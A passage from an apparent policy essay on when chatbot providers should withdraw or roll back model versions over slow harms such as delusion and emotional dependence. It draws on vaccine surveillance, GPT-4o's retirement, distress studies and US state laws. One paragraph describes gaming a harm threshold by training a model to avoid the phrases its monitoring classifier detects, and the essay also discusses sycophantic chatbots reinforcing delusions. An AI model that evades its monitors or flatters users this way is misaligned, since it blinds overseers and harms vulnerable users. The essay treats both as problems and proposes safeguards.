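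By July 1999, doctors and others had sent 15 reports of the condition to the national system for suspected side effects. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week after vaccination. The reports did not show an excess, but the CDC knew that such systems miss many cases, and it recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated. It compared infants who had the condition with similar infants who did not, and found a much higher risk soon after vaccination. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000.

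The reports were the fast measure and justified a pause, and the slower studies justified withdrawal about three months later. The CDC acted on the early signal, even though it was statistically weak, because it knew why the count was probably too low.

Chatbots are harder to monitor than the vaccine was. A vaccine dose has a date, and most of the extra cases followed within two weeks, whereas a person's exposure to a chatbot is spread over months and several versions. Hospitals recorded the bowel condition independently of the manufacturer, but the provider holds most of the evidence about what a chatbot said. Providers do have one advantage over the CDC, because they can assign versions at random from the first day.

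### Causation, gaming and seasons

A higher prevalence does not by itself show that the model caused anything. People who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot, and a company that attracts more of them will see its figures rise. Randomly assigning users to the two versions largely solves this problem, as it does for novelists and night workers. It does not show whether chatbots cause psychosis in general, but a provider choosing between two versions only needs to know which leads to fewer cases.

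Even when users are randomly assigned to model versions, a warmer model may encourage people to talk about symptoms they already had, so the group using it shows more signs of illness without being any sicker. The provider would then withdraw a version because people found it easy to confide in. The threshold for slow harms should therefore rely on surveys, clinical interviews or health records, and not only on what people type.

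A rollback threshold also gives the people responsible for the product a reason to narrow the definition of a case, retrain the classifier, or train the model to steer users away from the phrases the classifier recognises. Thurgood's error budget policy already allows for disputes over what counts, by making exceptions for miscategorised errors. A chatbot provider could freeze its definitions and classifier before each comparison, keep the slow measure out of training, and let outsiders audit the counts. Williams and Scurrell argue that internal evaluators will always be under pressure to confirm that a product is ready to launch. If they are right, the person who settles disputes should not report to the executive who wants the launch.

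A threshold can also fail without anyone cheating. If five updates in a row each raise prevalence by 8%, each stays under a 10% ceiling, but together they raise it by 47%. A provider can prevent this by compounding the measured increases and setting a second ceiling for the total.

Finally, the background rate of mental illness may change with the seasons, exams or the news. If signs of mania were a tenth more common in spring, prevalence would reach the draft ceiling every April without any change to the model. A fixed baseline of 0.07% is therefore unsafe. Prevalence in a holdout group during the same weeks is a better baseline because these outside changes affect both groups, so having a holdout group is nearly essential.

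### What developers have published

No developer appears to have published a user-level threshold for withdrawing a model. Companies may have undisclosed internal rules, but their public safety documents set other kinds of limits.

OpenAI's forecasts in its GPT-5.6 system card come closest on measurement. The company predicted a rise in disallowed sexual content but judged that the model still met its "safety bar", without saying what that bar was. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI uses the same phrase and says that it monitors these categories after launch and adjusts its safeguards as appropriate. After the sycophancy episode, the company promised to block launches over behaviour problems, but it gave no numerical threshold, and the promise does not cover withdrawing a model after launch.

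Most published thresholds concern dangerous capabilities rather than slow, rare harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It describes their thresholds as levels at which a specific capability would pose severe risks and require new protections. A chatbot can harm a lonely user without reaching any of these levels.

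xAI has published a numerical limit on a model's behaviour. Its 2025 framework, xAI (2025), covered malicious use and loss of control. A critical post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes its condition for deployment: a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. That is a test score, and it measures nothing about users. The company's newer framework, xAI (2026), lists sycophancy among the tendencies it measures and adds harmful manipulation to its main risks, by which it means people misusing a manipulative model to cause harm on a large scale. It also allows xAI to shut a system down temporarily if keeping it running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. The framework gives no figure for when that point is reached.

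## What a rollback leaves in place, and measures aimed at individual users

Suppose a provider did set such a figure, a new version reached it, and the provider restored the old version the same day. The office worker would open the app that evening still believing her department wanted her out. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, part of a single conversation's effect on policy opinions was still measurable months later. The office worker had two months of conversations, and she no longer phones the person most likely to disagree with her.

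### What the restored version inherits

A rollback changes the model but not the text it reads. The office worker's saved memories would still include the campaign against her as background. If she continued an old conversation, the restored version would read the withdrawn version's replies as its own earlier messages. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it likewise let people's existing conversations continue on the closest newer models, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

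Because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier messages, the restored version may take up the old theory. In the DelusionEval replays, even GPT-5.4 sometimes continued the delusional behaviour of the chatbot it had replaced. After a rollback, a provider could start everyone on a new conversation and delete the memories that ChatGPT saved while the bad version was in use, but this would also delete harmless memories, such as a note about a user's allergies.

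Some users are attached to the withdrawn model itself. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote after GPT-4o disappeared, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of the protest that followed, quotes this post.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reconstructs most of the dates below from OpenAI's records.

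| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o |
| Within days | OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option |
| 27 September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
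| 3 April 2026 | Business, enterprise and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |

OpenAI presented the August change as an upgrade. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Some users were already grieving. One told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another, whose chatbot was called Hugh, wrote: "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." The distress extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted to be able to choose the earlier model.

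Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours, while Lai says GPT-4o returned within days. Only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that it had since improved its newer models' personality and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

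That percentage is hard to interpret. In a service with several hundred million users, 0.1% is several hundred thousand people. If the figure covers all users and one in 20 of them pays, it equals 2% of paying users, the only ones who could choose the model. The 0.1% probably included many of the people who would miss the model most. In Wu's collection of 61,846 #keep4o posts, daily posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, at a higher level than when the model was first removed.

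The posts show why people objected. Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. In about 27%, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks. Demands about users' rights appeared in 27.7% of the posts about losing a choice and 14.9% of the others, but grief wasn't significantly more common in the first group. Restoring the choice of model may therefore calm a protest without doing much for people who are grieving. Among the posts in Wu's collection that included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the reason was trust or the continuity of a relationship in 37% and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28%.

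Neither collection shows how common these feelings were, because both include only people who had joined a campaign. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270.

### How much distress a withdrawal causes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 occasions when a company changed or ended a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of them, the researchers collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments in the relevant communities, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used classifiers to label each post or comment for signs of distress. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much the daily share with such signs jumped when the change took effect, using three unrelated communities to account for general shifts in mood.

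The first column gives results for an average event. The other two show how much larger the jump was when the change removed something users relied on to maintain the relationship, and when the company offered no practical help with the transition. A dash means the researchers found no effect reliable enough to report.

| Sign of distress | Change in odds, average event | Extra if the relationship was interrupted | Extra if there was no transition help |
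|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | – | – |
| Suicidal expression | +12% | +46% | – |
| Stress | +6% | +12% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35% | +49% |
| Depression | – | +10% | +8% |

Some of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% intervals for the average rise in suicidal expression, the extra stress and both depression figures include no change. The classifiers rely on words and short phrases, so a plea not to "kill" a model could count as a sign of suicidal thoughts. People may also have come to these forums because they were upset, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's health had changed. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access to a companion entirely or users had reacted badly, so milder cases are missing.

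The effects also seem to fade. Loneliness rose more where a company gave no help, but it then fell faster, and at the estimated rates the gap would close in about ten days. This estimate is a community average and excludes anyone who stopped posting.

How users react to a change probably depends on how central the relationship was to the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 with the companion app Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023. Replika's users showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In a related survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

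A rollback can therefore harm the dependent users it is meant to protect, but the risk depends heavily on timing. Do and colleagues rated the removal of GPT-4o as a high risk to users' relationships and the sycophantic update of April 2025 as a low risk, because people kept the same model during the update. That update lasted five days, which is probably too short for most people to form a relationship with a chatbot. A provider that acts on a fast measure will mostly withdraw versions that few people have grown attached to. If it waits 12 to 26 weeks for a slow measure, which may be necessary for a harm like dependence, the people it is trying to help will have had months to become attached.

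### Withdrawing a version gradually

Delusion and dependence call for different speeds. Someone in a delusional spiral may get worse with every further evening on the bad version, while someone who depends on it may be hurt by losing it overnight. The same person can be in both situations. A provider could deal with most of this by removing the version in stages:

| Stage | Who can still use the version | What the provider does |
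|---|---|---|
| First day | Existing users | Closes it to new users, corrects the worst behaviour through the system prompt, and announces the reason and a final date |
| Next four weeks | Existing users who ask to keep it | Lets them export conversations and try the replacement alongside it, and moves those with signs of delusion first, with human support |
| Final date | Nobody | Ends access and does not reverse the decision |

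Some of these steps have better evidence than others. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which advance warning reduced feelings of loss, particularly among strongly attached users. In Do and colleagues' own data, practical help was associated with a smaller rise in loneliness, but good communication alone showed no immediate benefit. Some companies have offered practical help. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations, and the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company closed.

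The firm final date is based on *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of posts in five Reddit communities. People who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck trying to undo it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. This suggests letting users choose their own last day before the deadline. It also suggests a drawback to GPT-4o's return in August 2025, which gave users good reason to think that protest could reverse the next removal too. However, the people who chose to leave may already have been more ready to do so, so the study cannot show that choosing caused the closure.

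OpenAI gave individual users 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's retirement and some business customers about two months. For later changes, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which an organisation can switch older models back on. Customers with workflows to protect have had longer transitions, although individuals may have more at stake emotionally.

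A staged withdrawal uses up some of the harm budget. Take the earlier example of a version that doubles the prevalence of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14% among 800 million users. If 1% of them keep it for four more weeks, the excess is:

8 million × 0.07% × 4 = 22,400 user-weeks

This is a tenth of the budget of 224,000. But the people who ask to keep a version are probably the ones it affects most. If their excess risk is ten times the average, they use up the whole budget.

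### Acting on one user or one session

A provider can also leave the model in place and intervene when a particular conversation or user gives cause for concern.

Break reminders, which ChatGPT already shows during very long sessions, are the simplest such measure. They depend only on session length, so the provider doesn't need a classifier or have to judge anyone's health. When OpenAI mentioned the reminders in August 2025, it did not say how long a session had to last or how many people stopped when reminded. A reminder after three hours would have reached Allan Brooks, but not the office worker, whose sessions were short. A provider could measure the effect by randomly varying when the reminder appears and comparing how much users chat and sleep over the following weeks.

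Routing sends a conversation to a different model when the system detects a sensitive subject. Wu reports that OpenAI announced such a router on 2 September 2025. It could send some conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, regardless of which model the user had selected. DelusionEval offers indirect evidence for routing, because its replays also switch a troubled conversation to a new model, and GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o. That evidence concerns the models' replies, and the people receiving them may react differently. Some ChatGPT users complained to one another that the router had interrupted established conversations and taken them away from the model they preferred for emotional subjects. Do and colleagues rate this kind of restriction as a high risk to users' relationships even though the service stays available. Routing may also make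 the chatbot turn formal just as someone who is merely sad confides in it.

Clearing or summarising the context removes earlier messages from what the model reads. A provider could do this when a conversation passes a certain length or when a grader finds that the chatbot has endorsed a delusion. Moore and colleagues found more delusional behaviour when the model had a longer history, which suggests that a shorter context would help. It would probably do less to reduce attachment, since memory made almost no difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Users may also resent losing history. When the companion app Chai experimentally limited visible chat history to the latest 14 days, people objected, saying that they went back to older conversations and resumed them.

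A summary can turn a user's suspicion into a fact for the next session, for example by recording that the office worker's colleagues exclude her. But if the provider deletes everything, the chatbot also loses any sign that she is unwell. OpenAI's safety summaries partly separate warning signs from the user's beliefs, because they keep notes on those signs for a limited time. A summary for delusions would have to record that a user holds a belief without presenting the belief as true.

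In August 2025, OpenAI was exploring one-click messages to a user's friends or relatives, with suggested wording to make reaching out easier. It was also considering letting users opt in to having ChatGPT contact a trusted person for them in severe cases. The one-click version leaves the decision with the user, so it cannot raise a false alarm. The automatic version depends on a classifier, so it could alarm many families needlessly. It can also miss real danger, as Common Sense Media's disputed test of parental alerts suggests. The office worker might well have named her sister as her contact, but nothing the worker said would have counted as severe.

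Limits on session length go further than reminders because they end the conversation. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November, and limited them to two hours a day until then. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban a much-needed intervention, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Those reactions show that stopping was painful for some people, but not whether they were better off a few months later. A daily limit would cap Brooks's exposure but would not affect someone who talks for half an hour every evening.

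### Choosing replies by their effect on the relationship

All of these measures take effect only after a trigger. In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) propose a system that assesses where the relationship is heading before every reply.

Picano and Niyato divide the relationship between user and chatbot into five stages. The user first treats the chatbot as a tool, then attributes feelings to it, adapts to its social role and becomes attached to it. In the last stage, which they count as harm, the chatbot displaces other people. The system can't observe the stage directly, so it estimates the probability of each from cues in the user's messages. It then chooses among five kinds of reply: encouraging companionship, agreeing, keeping to the task, challenging a claim, or directing the user towards other people.

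For each kind of reply, the system checks whether it could still keep the risk of harm over the next eight turns below a limit, such as 5%. It checks this under three assumptions about how the user responds, and rules out any kind of reply that fails under any of them. From the rest, it picks the kind that leaves open the most safe and useful ways for the conversation to continue. A neural network trained on many simulated plans estimates this quickly.

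The researchers tested the system on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. They measured usefulness by averaging scores they had assigned in advance, which ranged from 0.25 (directing the user to other people) to 1 (encouraging companionship).

| Method | Conversations that reached the harmful stage | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most useful reply | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| Imitate the sycophancy of existing chatbots | 67.7% | 0.757 |
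| Filter with memory of earlier messages | 3.3% | 0.675 |
| Filter based on the latest message | 2.7% | 0.665 |
| Planner, two replies ahead | 2.7% | 0.670 |
| Planner, seven replies ahead | 0.2% | 0.624 |

The short-range planner prevented no more harm than the filter that considered only the latest message, although the planner directed users to other people less often (in 18% of turns instead of 28%). Even that filter is more sophisticated than an ordinary per-response grader, because it estimates the user's stage and the risk that the next reply will worsen it. Planning helped more when the researchers weakened the protective replies, because a relationship at an advanced stage was then harder to repair.

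The simulated users are tables of probabilities. An encouraging reply makes them about 7.4 times as likely to move up a stage as a neutral one does. Before adjusting for the type of user, a neutral reply gives them a one-in-eight chance of moving back. The limit on risk holds for a real person only if one of the three assumed models describes them, and no trial has measured how far a single reply moves anyone. Even with simulated users, the planner misjudged the user's current stage in 44% of turns. Thirty turns cover at most one long evening, while the office worker's relationship with her chatbot took two months to develop.

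### What the law already counts

Some laws already set rules by time or by individual user. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it could include a general assistant. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours of continuing use.

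New York applies a similar interval to everyone. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The office worker, who already knew she was not talking to a human, would have received about sixty of these notices in two months.

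Both states also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The reporting and enforcement rules matter most to a provider considering a rollback:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Three hours of continuing use by a known minor, or a user's suicidal expression | The start of an interaction, three hours of continuing use, or a user's suicidal expression |
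| What the operator reports | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, and its protocols | The notice and protocol sections require no report |
| When | Every year from 1 July 2027 | – |
| What could stop the service | Having no protocol | Having no protocol |

California bars an operator from letting its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains the protocol. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) likewise makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without one. These rules apply whichever model version is running, and neither requires an operator to withdraw a version once harm among users reaches a set level. An operator could meet all these duties while its chatbot slowly deepened someone's delusion. Californians who are injured because an operator broke the law can sue for an injunction and damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

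Other jurisdictions have different kinds of duties. China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for reports of serious incidents. Someone has to recognise that a chatbot played a part before they can report an incident, and this took months in the case of Jim, the sign-maker who used Grok.

California's annual count will reveal little about slow harms. It counts referrals instead of people, so one user who receives ten referrals adds as much to the total as ten users who receive one each. It has no denominator, and a rise could come from more users in crisis, more users overall or a better detector. The law also limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include the model version. The first reports will cover 2026, so the public won't learn of a referral made that January until at least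 17 months later.
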